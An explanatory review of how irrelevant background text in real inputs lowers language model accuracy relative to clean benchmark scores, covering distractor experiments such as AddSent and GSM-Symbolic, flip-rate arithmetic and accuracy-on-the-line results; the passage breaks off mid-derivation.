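# Background context in real inputs and the gap between benchmark accuracy and deployed reliability

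## What benchmark items leave out, and the terms used to describe it

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known correct answers, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and customers use them to compare models. Most benchmark questions are short and contain little beyond what is needed to answer them. Messages to a deployed system tend to contain much more, such as the story behind the question, a pasted file, search results or an hour of earlier conversation. Researchers disagree about how much this extra text changes a model's answers when the correct answer stays the same, and therefore about how well benchmark scores predict performance in use.

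A benchmark item might consist only of this arithmetic problem: "Jessica is six years older than Claire, and Claire will be 20 in two years. How old is Jessica now?" The answer is 24. In real use, the same problem might come from a father filling in a travel insurance form. He tells a chat assistant that the family flies to Lisbon on the 14th, that the policy costs 60 euros a head, that the website has rejected his form twice, and that he can never keep the girls' ages straight. He then gives the same two facts about their ages and asks the same question, which has the same answer.

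Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built a test set on this contrast, with Jessica's problem as their example. Their complaint about existing benchmarks was that all the information in a problem matters to its solution, as in an exam, whereas real problems come with related facts that may or may not matter. So they took 100 arithmetic problems, kept every original sentence and inserted one more. In Jessica's case the new sentence puts Claire's father at three times Jessica's age twenty years ago, which leaves the answer at 24. (Taken literally, it also makes him 14 when Claire was born. Inserted sentences can be odd in this way, and some objections to such tests start from there.)

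### Task content and background

An input of this kind has two parts. Write it as x = (t, b). Here t is the task content, meaning the question and whatever the solver needs in order to answer it, and b is the background context, text that accompanies the task and has no bearing on the correct answer. A clean item is an input with b empty or nearly so. A distractor is text that an experimenter writes or selects in order to play the part of b. If y(t, b) stands for the correct answer to the whole input, then adding b is label-preserving when

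y(t, b) = y(t, ∅),

that is, when the correct answer (the "label", in machine-learning usage) is the same with the background as without it. The condition concerns the correct answer only. The model's own answer may or may not change, and the experiments measure how often it does.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this condition into a routine check. Its invariance test, adapted from software engineering, applies a label-preserving change to an input and counts a failure if the model's prediction differs. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) states the same requirement for guardrails, the separate classifiers that label a user's query or a model's response safe or unsafe. The paper studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds documents and the system adds them to the user's query before the model reads it.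 A harmful query is still harmful with five harmless encyclopedia passages attached, so the guardrail should give the same verdict with or without them.

Real systems produce a lot of background text. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, a study of how stray text interferes with an answer, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write that a current model "rarely sees a bare question" because the prompt also contains retrieved passages, tool results, bits of conversation and traces of earlier steps. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) give the example of a coding agent that reads long source files and execution logs before making one small edit.

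The split between t and b is less clear than the notation implies. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that their inserted sentences did not change the solutions. Zhang and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by using pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters with almost no content. When they used web pages and other real text, they warned that something related to the question might appear by chance. Nobody has run such a check on a real message, and some of the detail in it may matter. A patient's kidney disease, for example, can change the right dose of a drug, and it then belongs to t even if it looks incidental. The split also depends on the task. The same chemistry article may be evidence that a question-answering model needs and background for a guardrail judging whether the user's query is harmful.

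### Clean accuracy, deployed accuracy and distribution shift

Clean accuracy is the share of clean items a model answers correctly. Deployed accuracy is the share it answers correctly among the inputs it receives in use. The two can differ because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used to train or test a model and those it receives later. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which such shifts arise naturally. In one, a model learns to identify tumours on tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another.

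Statisticians distinguish several kinds of shift, and the distinction settles which kind background produces. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey, splits the joint distribution of inputs and labels into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

The factor p(x) is how often each input occurs. The factor p(y | x) describes the task by specifying which label goes with a given input. A covariate shift changes only p(x), while a label shift changes only p(y | x). The survey's example of a label shift is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. Label-preserving background produces a covariate shift. Benchmarks rarely include inputs like the father's message about the insurance form, but the same rule still makes 24 the right answer.

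None of this establishes how large the effect is. Koh and colleagues excluded some datasets from their collection because their shifts caused no appreciable drop in performance. They also cautioned that a model that withstands synthetic shifts, such as noise added to photographs, may not withstand the shifts that arise in deployment.

Background is also only one part of the gap between clean and deployed accuracy, since users ask different questions from the ones in the benchmark, some harder and some easier. It helps to put a third quantity between them. Call it accuracy with background: the model's accuracy on the same benchmark items after an experimenter has added background to each. Then

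deployed − clean = (with background − clean) + (deployed − with background).

Experiments with added text measure the difference between clean accuracy and accuracy with background. Any further difference between accuracy with background and deployed accuracy has other causes: a different mix of questions, different users, and any mismatch between the experimenter's distractors and the text in real messages.

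### Rewording, typos and attacks

Other changes to an input can also leave the label unchanged, and researchers often test them alongside added text. Rewording replaces t with another t of the same meaning. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tests this with five paraphrases of each multiple-choice question. Across the original and its paraphrases, models chose at least two different answers for 15% to 30% of questions. None of these inputs contained background text, so the result is evidence about how far benchmark scores depend on wording, not about the effect of surrounding text.

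Typos damage t itself rather than adding text around it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested five sentiment classifiers on both kinds of change, using tweets to airlines. The classifiers failed on 3.8% to 10.4% of the tests that swapped two neighbouring characters, and on 7.4% to 24.8% of the tests that added a random web address or user handle, a very small amount of background. Each of the five did worse on the added text than on the typos.

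Ordinary background differs from a deliberate attack in who picks the text. An attacker looks for the b that makes the model fail, so the failure rate describes the worst text the attacker could find. Nobody picks ordinary background for that purpose. She et al. drew theirs from Wikipedia and distinguished their work from research on poisoned document collections. The distinction is less clear for distractors, because an experimenter selects them. Zhang et al. cite one project that found its distractors by automated search for text that lowers performance, and a result from that kind of search fits better with attacks than with ordinary background.

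### Five kinds of context

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) objected in *Llama See, Llama Do* that work on retrieval calls any text "irrelevant" if it lacks the information needed to answer correctly. If the prompt asks which continent Greece is in, that definition covers "Japan is in Asia", the false statement "Greece is in Asia" and a remark about Lionel Messi, which are very unlikely to all influence a model equally. Recent work instead uses five classes, which Kukreja and colleagues illustrate with the prompt "The capital of Germany is ____".

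| Class | What the added text is | Example | Background? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | A statement that contains the correct answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | No |
| Counterfactual | A claim that a competing answer is true | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | No |
| Related | The same kind of fact about something else | "The capital of France is Paris." | Yes |
| Irrelevant | A coherent statement from an unrelated domain | "Computers are useful." | Yes |
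| Random | An arbitrary word or short string | "Calculator." | Yes, but mainly in experiments |

Golden text is evidence, so it belongs to the task content. Counterfactual text also bears on the answer and can even change which answer is correct. If an attached document says that Germany's capital is Munich, a user who asks for the capital according to that document should get Munich. Irrelevant and random text are clearly background. Related text counts as background here too, because a sentence about Paris is not evidence about Germany, and the label is Berlin with or without it. The definition of background does not presume harm, and related text can help. Niu and colleagues gave the model Llama-3.1-8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of" and found "love" and "football" among its top continuations. After a sentence about Russia and Russian, the top continuations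 shifted to Spanish.

Older papers use some of these words differently. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) sorts retrieved documents into gold, relevant, distracting and random. Its distracting documents are the ones a search engine ranks highest among those without the answer, such as a passage on the colour of Joséphine's horse when the question is about Napoleon's. They correspond roughly to the related class. Its random documents are passages sampled from Wikipedia, which would be irrelevant under the five-way scheme. The reported accuracy gain of up to 35% from random documents therefore applies to coherent encyclopedia text, not stray words.

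### Flips, and what an unchanged score can hide

An item flips when a model's output on the clean item differs from its output on the same item with background added. The flip is negative if a right answer became wrong and positive if a wrong answer became right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used these terms in *Positive-Congruent Training* for software updates, where the model changes and the inputs stay fixed, whereas She and colleagues keep the model fixed and change the input. The flip rate is the share of items that flip. It can be computed without correct labels because it only compares the model's two outputs. A guardrail has two possible verdicts, so each of its flips is either negative or positive. When more answers are possible, a wrong answer can also change to a different wrong answer, which raises the flip rate without changing accuracy.

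The link between flips and accuracy takes two lines to derive. Among N items, let a be the number the model gets right both times, n the number that go from right to wrong, and p the number that go from wrong to right. Clean accuracy is (a + n)/N and accuracy with background is (a + p)/N. Subtract one from the other, and

accuracy with background = clean accuracy − n/N + p/N.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 clean items right. Adding background context makes 80 of those 900 answers wrong (negative flips) and 30 of the other 100 right (positive flips). Accuracy falls from 90% to (900 − 80 + 30)/1,000, or 85%, and the flip rate is 11%, because 110 outputs changed. If there were 80 positive flips instead of 30, accuracy would stay at 90% even though the flip rate would be 16%.

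| | Right both times | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong both times | Accuracy with background | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 positive flips | 820 | 80 | 30 | 70 | 85% | 11% |
| 80 positive flips | 820 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 90% | 16% |

Both rows assume that items wrong both times keep the same wrong answer. With 80 flips each way, accuracy is 90%, the same as the clean score, although 16% of the outputs are different. Someone who compared only the two scores would conclude that the background had no effect.

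Accuracy changes by p − n and the flip rate is p + n, so accuracy can never change by more than the flip rate. A team with no labels for its own traffic can use this to bound the change. If 11% of outputs flip when the background is removed, accuracy has changed by at most 11 points. An unchanged score also limits the flip rate. A positive flip can only happen on an item the model originally got wrong, so a model at 90% accuracy can have at most 10% of items flip each way, or 20% in total, if its score stays the same. For a model at 98%, the maximum total is 4%.

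Flips in opposite directions do sometimes cancel exactly, though the clearest cases come from causes other than background. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point; both scored 78.3%, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found flips in both directions when language models were compressed to make them cheaper to run, even where accuracy stayed similar. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that in 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model's accuracy equals the original's to the last digit, and in half of those 145 the two models disagree on more than 7% of items. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 questions (17.17%) went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right, though equal counts are more likely to occur by chance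 in a set that small.

Zhang and colleagues report the same two-way pattern for background itself. They measure it by instability (INS), the average absolute change per item in the probability of a correct answer, and worst-tail degradation (WTD), the average loss among the worst-affected tenth of items. Probabilities suit models that sample their output, because such a model can change its answer when run again on the identical input, and a raw flip count therefore includes some flips that the background did not cause.

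### Three views of the gap

One view is that clean scores overstate reliability because models lose correct answers when ordinary background surrounds the question. Others hold that clean scores remain a usable guide because positive flips, where added context turns a wrong answer into a correct one, offset much of the loss, so average accuracy changes little, at least for strong models. A third view is that added-context tests exaggerate the problem because experimenters build or pick distractors that users rarely send, such as pages of invented words.

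## The view that clean scores overstate reliability

People who think clean scores overstate reliability point to the design of benchmark items. If the answer depends on every sentence in an item, a model never has to work out which sentences are relevant. It can get a high score without that ability, even though most messages in deployment require it.

A model can answer a benchmark question correctly without having the ability it is meant to test. Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and the question is how many he has. A solver that works out what the total depends on answers 190, and so does one that has only learned to turn every number in the text into a step of the calculation. A benchmark made up of such questions would give both the same score. If the problem also mentions that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than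 average, the first solver still answers 190, but the second subtracts five and answers 185. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) gave this version to OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B in *GSM-Symbolic*, and both models answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that solvers learn to use every number in a problem because the training problems, like the test problems, contained only the information a solution needs. If so, the habit would have worked throughout training. Ribeiro and colleagues complained more generally that held-out test items often share the biases of the training items, so the same habits score well in evaluation.

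The experiments behind this view date from 2017 to 2024, and newer systems have replaced the models they tested, so their numbers don't describe current systems. They can still show that a model can score high on clean inputs and yet be poor at ignoring irrelevant text.

### Sentences that resemble the question

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, ran the earliest of these experiments on SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. The usual score is F1, which gives partial credit when a model's answer shares some words with the correct one. The best system of the time scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2, so the task looked nearly solved.

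The AddSent program builds a distractor sentence from the question. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it swaps some words for antonyms or closely related words, changing ABC to NBC and domestic to foreign. It then picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park", and combines it with the altered question to form a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three more reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the true answer. The program then tries each remaining sentence at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer.

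One paragraph in the test mentions that quarterback John Elway was 38 when he won Super Bowl XXXIII. The added sentence, which counts as related text in the five-way scheme, reads "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A model that had correctly answered Elway when asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII answered Jeff Dean after the sentence was added.

An attacker can try several sentences and keep the one that hurts the model most, but testing this way reveals little about the effect of ordinary background. Jia and Liang therefore ran a variant, AddOneSent, that picks one of the approved sentences at random without querying the model. The table gives average F1 scores, and the 46.6 is the mean of the sixteen scores they list.

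| | No added sentence | One approved sentence at random | Worst of up to five sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The models lost 39 points with selection and about 29 without it, so roughly three quarters of the loss came from the sentences themselves. The random version is the fairer test, as the row for people shows. If five groups answer the same question, at least one will quite often make a mistake, and keeping the worst result counts that mistake as harm. With one random sentence, people lost only 3.4 points. When the worst-case sentence made a model fail, 96.6% of the wrong answers were taken from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people.

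A further variant, AddAny, does not require grammatical text. It searches for the ten English words that most reduce a model's score. It lowered the average score of four models from 75.7 to 6.7, a drop that measures their vulnerability to attacks.

Some of the best evidence for the overstatement view comes from retraining. Jia and Liang retrained one model with AddSent sentences in its training data, and its F1 score on AddSent items rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then used a different set of fake answers and moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph. On these altered items, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the original scored 34.3. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes a successor, *AddSent-Diverse*, that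 varies the added sentences to stop models from learning such clues.

By 2020, scores had risen considerably. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a version of BERT-large, a newer language model, that scored 93.2 on SQuAD, above the human score of 91.2. It still changed its answer in 9.8% of tests when they added an irrelevant sentence to the paragraph. This rate measures changed answers, and the added sentences did not come from AddSent, so we cannot tell from it how much of the earlier loss had gone.

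### Text that carries no information

A sentence that imitates the question is a hard thing to ignore. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, added text that carries no information at all. In natural language inference a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or settles nothing (neutral). An AddSent sentence could change that relation. A tautology cannot, because a statement that is true in every possible case adds nothing to what it joins:

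p ∧ True = p.

So adding a tautology such as "and true is true" to p or h doesn't change the relation between them.

In one example the premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", and the hypothesis becomes "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true". A second test adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, and a third adds "and true is true" five times to the premise. The scores below are averages over the six models, calculated from Naik and colleagues' results on test items from the same genres as the training data. Guessing would score 33%.

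| Added text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.5% |
| "and true is true", after the hypothesis | 53.3% |
| "and true is true" five times, after the premise | 52.8% |
| "and false is not true", after the hypothesis | 47.2% |

The model with the best clean score, 74.2%, fell furthest on the last test, to 39.5%. Human annotators who labelled a sample of the altered pairs agreed with the original label 91% of the time with the single tautology and 85% with the five, about the same as for the unaltered dataset.

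Most of the new errors were pairs that the models wrongly called neutral. For one system, such errors rose from 32.9% to 84.7% of all mistakes. The word "not" did not push the models towards contradiction, although Naik and colleagues had expected it to. Their explanation is that the models treated shared words as a sign of entailment, and the extra words diluted the overlap. Counting shared words works well on clean items, so a high score on them does not show that a model understands the sentences.

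Retraining failed here as it did on SQuAD. A simple model trained on "and false is not true" improved from 51.4% to 68.9% on that phrase, but scored 49.0% when the tautology was "green is not red".

The web addresses and handles that Ribeiro and colleagues added to tweets are much closer to what a system meets in use than the phrase "and true is true". One altered tweet reads "@JetBlue that selfie was extreme. @pi9QDK", where the only change is the handle at the end. A classifier failed a test if its predicted label changed and the label's probability moved by more than 0.1, so small shifts across the decision boundary did not count. Three of the five classifiers were commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which all listed social media among the intended uses. These products failed on 9.6%, 13.4% and 24.8% of the tests. The other two were research models with accuracies of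 92.7% and 94.8% on the standard sentiment benchmark, and they failed on 11.4% and 7.4%.

That is good evidence that harmless, ordinary text changed the output of systems on sale in 2019 and 2020. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because the tweets weren't labeled with correct answers and some of the changes may have corrected errors.

### Arithmetic with something to ignore

Shi and colleagues extended the argument to large language models prompted with instructions and examples. They inserted many different sentences into each of 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths questions, to produce 58,052 items, and ran their experiments on a sample of 4,000. The inserted sentences vary in whether they stay on the problem's topic, whether they mention a relative or neighbour of someone in it, and whether the number they contain is similar in size to those in the problem.

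In one item, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she spends on soap in a year. The correct answer is $48. The inserted sentence is about Maria's neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 got the item wrong under two prompting methods. Under least-to-most prompting, where the model first breaks the problem into smaller questions, it applied the neighbour's 10 months to Maria and answered $960. Under chain-of-thought prompting, where a worked example leads the model to write out its steps, the inserted sentence still caused an error, but the model answered $96 without using the 10 in its calculation.

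With chain-of-thought prompting, the model solved 95% of the original problems but 72.4% of those with an inserted sentence. Accuracy fell less with least-to-most prompting, from 94% to 77.5%.

Those starting figures need some care because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. On a GSM8K set without that filter, the same chain-of-thought prompt scored 60.3%. The filter lets in problems solved by luck, and almost any edit might undo a lucky answer, so part of the drop may have little to do with the irrelevance of the added text. Luck can't explain all of the drop, though, because the filter applied equally to problems with off-topic and on-topic additions. Accuracy was 80.7% with off-topic sentences, such as one that gives somebody's shoe size, but 63.1% with on-topic ones.

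Under a stricter measure, a problem counts as solved only if the model answers it correctly whatever sentence is inserted. The model solved six of the 100 problems by this measure with chain-of-thought prompting and 18 with least-to-most. Each problem appears about 40 times in the sample, so the measure reflects the risk that at least one phrasing will cause a wrong answer. A typical user's experience is much closer to the average accuracy.

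The same paper tried several remedies. The table shows them for chain-of-thought prompting with code-davinci-002.

| Prompt | Accuracy with an inserted sentence | Problems solved in every version |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary worked example | 72.4% | 6 of 100 |
| Worked example that contains an irrelevant sentence | 76.8% | 14 of 100 |
| Ordinary example plus an instruction to ignore irrelevant information | 77.8% | 15 of 100 |
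| Majority vote over 20 attempts | 88.1% | 30 of 100 |

The instruction read, "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." Voting helped most, and combined with least-to-most prompting it reached 93.4%, with 45 problems solved in every version. At least one of the 20 attempts was right for 99.7% of the items, so the model could nearly always set irrelevant text aside, though not on every attempt. This counts against a strong reading of the view that clean scores overstate reliability, in which the model lacks that ability.

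The remedies also show how a clean score can mislead a developer who is choosing between prompts. On ordinary GSM8K problems, accuracy was 60.3% without the instruction and 58.8% with it, a difference that Shi and colleagues do not count as a real drop. A developer going by those scores would leave the instruction out, but it raised accuracy by 5.4 points when the problem contained an irrelevant sentence. The same developer would choose a longer prompt with four worked examples, which raised the ordinary score from 60.3% to 66.3%. On distracted problems that need more than two steps, however, the longer prompt lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 69.4%, or from 76.0% to 70.6% when both prompts included the instruction. It did help on two-step distracted problems.

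One of their tests used unaltered reports of American football games, in which most sentences are irrelevant to a given question. The instruction improved scores by 1.5 points with chain-of-thought prompting and 1.0 with least-to-most. The chain-of-thought gain was much smaller than on the altered problems. Natural background may be less distracting, or the instruction may work less well on long passages. The experiment did not include trimmed versions of the reports, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

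Mirzadeh and colleagues made the irrelevant text harder to spot. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates so that a program could change the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. For a set called NoOp, they added a clause about the objects in the problem that doesn't affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the kiwis being counted are small. In another problem, Liam buys erasers, notebooks and paper, and the added clause mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. He owes $291 at the prices given, but OpenAI's o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

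The paper also includes harder problems, made by adding clauses that do affect the answer, such as a discount on large bills. The comparison with these problems is the most useful part of the paper for this question. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Template problems | Two more clauses, both needed | One more clause, irrelevant | Loss from the irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
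| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

Every model in the table scored lower when problems had one added irrelevant clause than when they had two added necessary ones. Some of the weakest models in the study showed the reverse, but both their scores were close to zero. The extra necessary clauses did not lower o1-preview's score, so length and difficulty are poor explanations for the 15 points it lost on NoOp. The two scores fit the claim that ignoring irrelevant text is a separate skill, which a benchmark can leave untested even as its problems get harder. The paper's headline 65% drop is slightly larger than the 62.7 in the table because it is measured from the original GSM8K score.

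Examples in the prompt did little good this time. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave the models eight worked problems that each contained a clause to ignore, but Llama-3-8B's score did not change and Phi-3's fell slightly. They concluded that current models match patterns from training and cannot reason formally. That claim is hard to reconcile with a model that gets 77.4% of these items right, but the overstatement view doesn't depend on it. The view rests only on the finding that two models with scores in the low nineties on clean items fell to 54.1% and 77.4% when the items included an irrelevant clause.

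Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 that several of the differences Mirzadeh and colleagues reported were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues agree that this follows if one accepts their critics' assumptions. The dispute mostly concerns the small gaps between GSM8K and the template problems. The NoOp losses are several times the roughly four-point spread reported between versions of the test.

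### When the background gives the answer away

A benchmark can also overstate reliability with background of its own. The requirement that y(t, b) = y(t, ∅) only says that the background does not determine the correct answer. It may still predict that answer statistically. In symbols,

p(y | b) ≠ p(y)

within the benchmark, so a model that reads b and ignores t will beat chance. A model that relies on b then loses part of its accuracy in a setting where b is missing or no longer goes with the same labels.

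Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found a large example of this in the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents. RVL-CDIP holds 400,000 page images in 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and memo. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and 92% of them carry an identification code from the litigation. The code has no bearing on whether a page is a letter or an invoice, but a classifier given only features of the codes sorted the pages with 69% accuracy. Guessing among 16 equally common categories would get about 6%. When Larson and Leach removed the codes, a state-of-the-art model lost 11.0 points.

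A company's own mail has no litigation codes for a model to use. When the audit tested models on documents from other sources, those that used only the page image lost up to 28 points, while those that used the text lost 3 to 4. These documents also differ in other ways, so the codes could explain at most those 28 points. Few published results would have revealed the problem, because 23 of the 34 papers that Larson and Leach surveyed tested document classification only on RVL-CDIP.

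Yet the benchmark's defects distorted scores in both directions. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, which marks correct answers as errors, and 35.2% of test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, which tends to raise scores. With these and the other defects repaired, the 13 models retrained for the audit were 0.9 to 2.9 points more accurate than before. This suggests that models can learn to manage without the codes if their training pages lack them. The benchmark overstates reliability for a model that is trained on pages with the codes and then used on pages without them.

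### From test items to deployment

The argument applies to deployed systems only if adding the text leaves the correct answer unchanged. The evidence for this is uneven. Jia and Liang gave their altered items to people, Naik and colleagues had annotators relabel a sample, and Shi and colleagues checked their sentences by hand. For some NoOp items, it is less clear that the answer stays the same. One gives the prices of sourdough loaves and muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader who expects every sentence to matter could reasonably subtract the donated items, as o1-preview and o1-mini did.

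The background must also be typical of what users send, and here the argument needs a number that none of these experiments supplies. Suppose that a share q of real inputs carries background of the tested kind, and that it costs d points of accuracy on those inputs. If the rest behave like clean items, the clean score overstates accuracy by

q × d.

Adding NoOp clauses lowers o1-preview's accuracy by 15.3 points. If one input in ten contained such a clause, the clean score would overstate accuracy by about 1.5 points, and if every input did, by 15.3. Web addresses and handles are common in tweets, so they may have appeared in a large share of the inputs to Amazon's classifier, but their effect on accuracy is unknown because the tweets had no labels. Sentences in the style of AddSent are probably rare outside experiments, so the 29-point drop they cause is less worrying than its size suggests.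 The encyclopedia passages in the guardrail tests are closer to everyday input than NoOp clauses or AddSent sentences.

Finally, the effect has to persist in the models people now use. Among the six *GSM-Symbolic* models in the table above, the loss ranges from 62.7 points for Phi-3-mini to 15.3 for o1-preview. That last model dates from September 2024, and several generations of stronger systems have followed. If d is now small, clean scores overstate reliability only slightly, even when q is close to one.

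## The view that clean scores remain a usable guide

A clean score can overstate a model's accuracy in deployment and still be useful. If realistic inputs lower every model's accuracy by an amount that depends mostly on its clean accuracy, the model with the best clean score is still the best one to buy, and anyone who knows the usual loss can correct for it. People who defend benchmarks in this way can accept that models do worse on untidy inputs, since they claim only that the losses follow a pattern.

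The main evidence for the pattern comes from two studies published in 2020 and 2021. Newer systems have since replaced the models they tested, and both studies changed much more about the inputs than the background. The sizes of the drops are therefore of historical interest only, but the relation between clean and shifted scores may still hold for newer models.

### Old models on new passages

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on four new sets of questions, one each for passages from Wikipedia, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched the passage lengths to SQuAD's and hired crowdworkers to write and answer questions using nearly the same procedure as the original project, so differences between the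 four sets should come mainly from the source of the text. In one New York Times passage, the speaker recalls that Robert F. Kennedy had 11 kids and was the seventh of nine, and the question asks how many kids Kennedy had. The "nine" is a naturally occurring example of the kind of distractor that AddSent created artificially.

The table compares F1 scores on each new set with scores on the original test. The last two columns describe the straight line that best predicts a model's new score from its old one. R² is the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for.

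| Source of passages | Average change, models | Average change, people | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −1.5 | −2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | −3.8 | −0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | −14.0 | −2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | −17.4 | −3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The Wikipedia row addresses a separate worry, that years of tuning models against the same SQuAD test may have inflated the later scores. If so, later models should have lost more than earlier ones on fresh questions, but they did not.

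The people in the table were the researchers themselves, who each practised on 500 questions first. They lost three points on the Amazon reviews while the models lost 17.4, so the models' drop reflects a real weakness and not just harder text. The weakness affected nearly all the models in proportion, and those with higher SQuAD scores generally scored higher on every new set too.

### The probit scale

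Subtracting the same number of points from every model would not correct the Amazon scores. An older system called BiDAF lost 21 points there, and a version of BERT lost 12. Miller and colleagues got a better fit by converting both scores to the probit scale before drawing the line:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + b.

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the range near 100%, where each additional point is harder to gain, so going from 90% to 95% covers the same distance as going from 50% to 64%.

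A clean accuracy of 90% is 1.28 on the probit scale. If a = 1 and b = −0.5, this becomes 0.78, which converts back to about 78%. A clean accuracy of 95% is 1.64, which becomes 1.14, or about 87%.

| Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Points lost | Errors multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 51.0% | 19.0 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 78.3% | 11.7 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 87.4% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 96.6% | 2.4 | 3.4 |

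Under this relation, better models lose fewer points, but their error rates grow by a larger factor. The small average changes that researchers report for frontier models can therefore mean large relative increases in errors. For a model that was 99% accurate, a loss of 2.4 points more than triples the error rate, from 1% to 3.4%.

The same form fits the Amazon results well. Setting a = 1 and b = −0.58 gives the predictions below for seven models whose scores the paper lists. (The two values come from arithmetic on these seven scores, not from the paper's own fit.)

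| Model | SQuAD F1 | Predicted Amazon F1 | Actual Amazon F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 85.9 | 81.7 |
| XLNET-123 | 94.9 | 85.4 | 85.7 |
| Tuned BERT-1seq Large | 93.3 | 82.1 | 82.5 |
| BERT-Large Baseline | 92.7 | 80.9 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF+SelfAttention+ELMo | 85.9 | 69.0 | 69.2 |
| Jenga | 82.8 | 64.3 | 64.1 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.6 | 56.2 |

Six of the seven predictions are within half a point. The exception is XLNet, which had the best SQuAD score but ranked fifth on Amazon. It also lost nearly 10 F1 points on the New York Times passages, far more than the related model XLNET-123.

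### Why scores fall on a line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same relation in image recognition. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on its original test with its accuracy on a shifted one. On the probit scale, a straight line fit the results with an R² of 0.997 for a rebuilt version of a standard image test and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. Increasing model size, training time or the amount of data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not above it.

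One explanation starts from how two models' mistakes overlap. For any models A and B,

accuracy(A) − accuracy(B) = P(A right, B wrong) − P(A wrong, B right).

If A is the stronger model, the last term tends to be small, because A gets most of B's correct answers right too. Mania and Sra (2020) observed this for standard image models in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* and proved that it forces accuracies close to a line unless the shift is large. The ranking also survives because A cannot fall far behind B as long as the last term stays small on the new inputs. Background context could make that term large by distracting A on questions that B still answers correctly.

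Miller, Taori and colleagues offer a second explanation, based on a simplified model of data. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds in a space with d dimensions, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. Then, with high probability,

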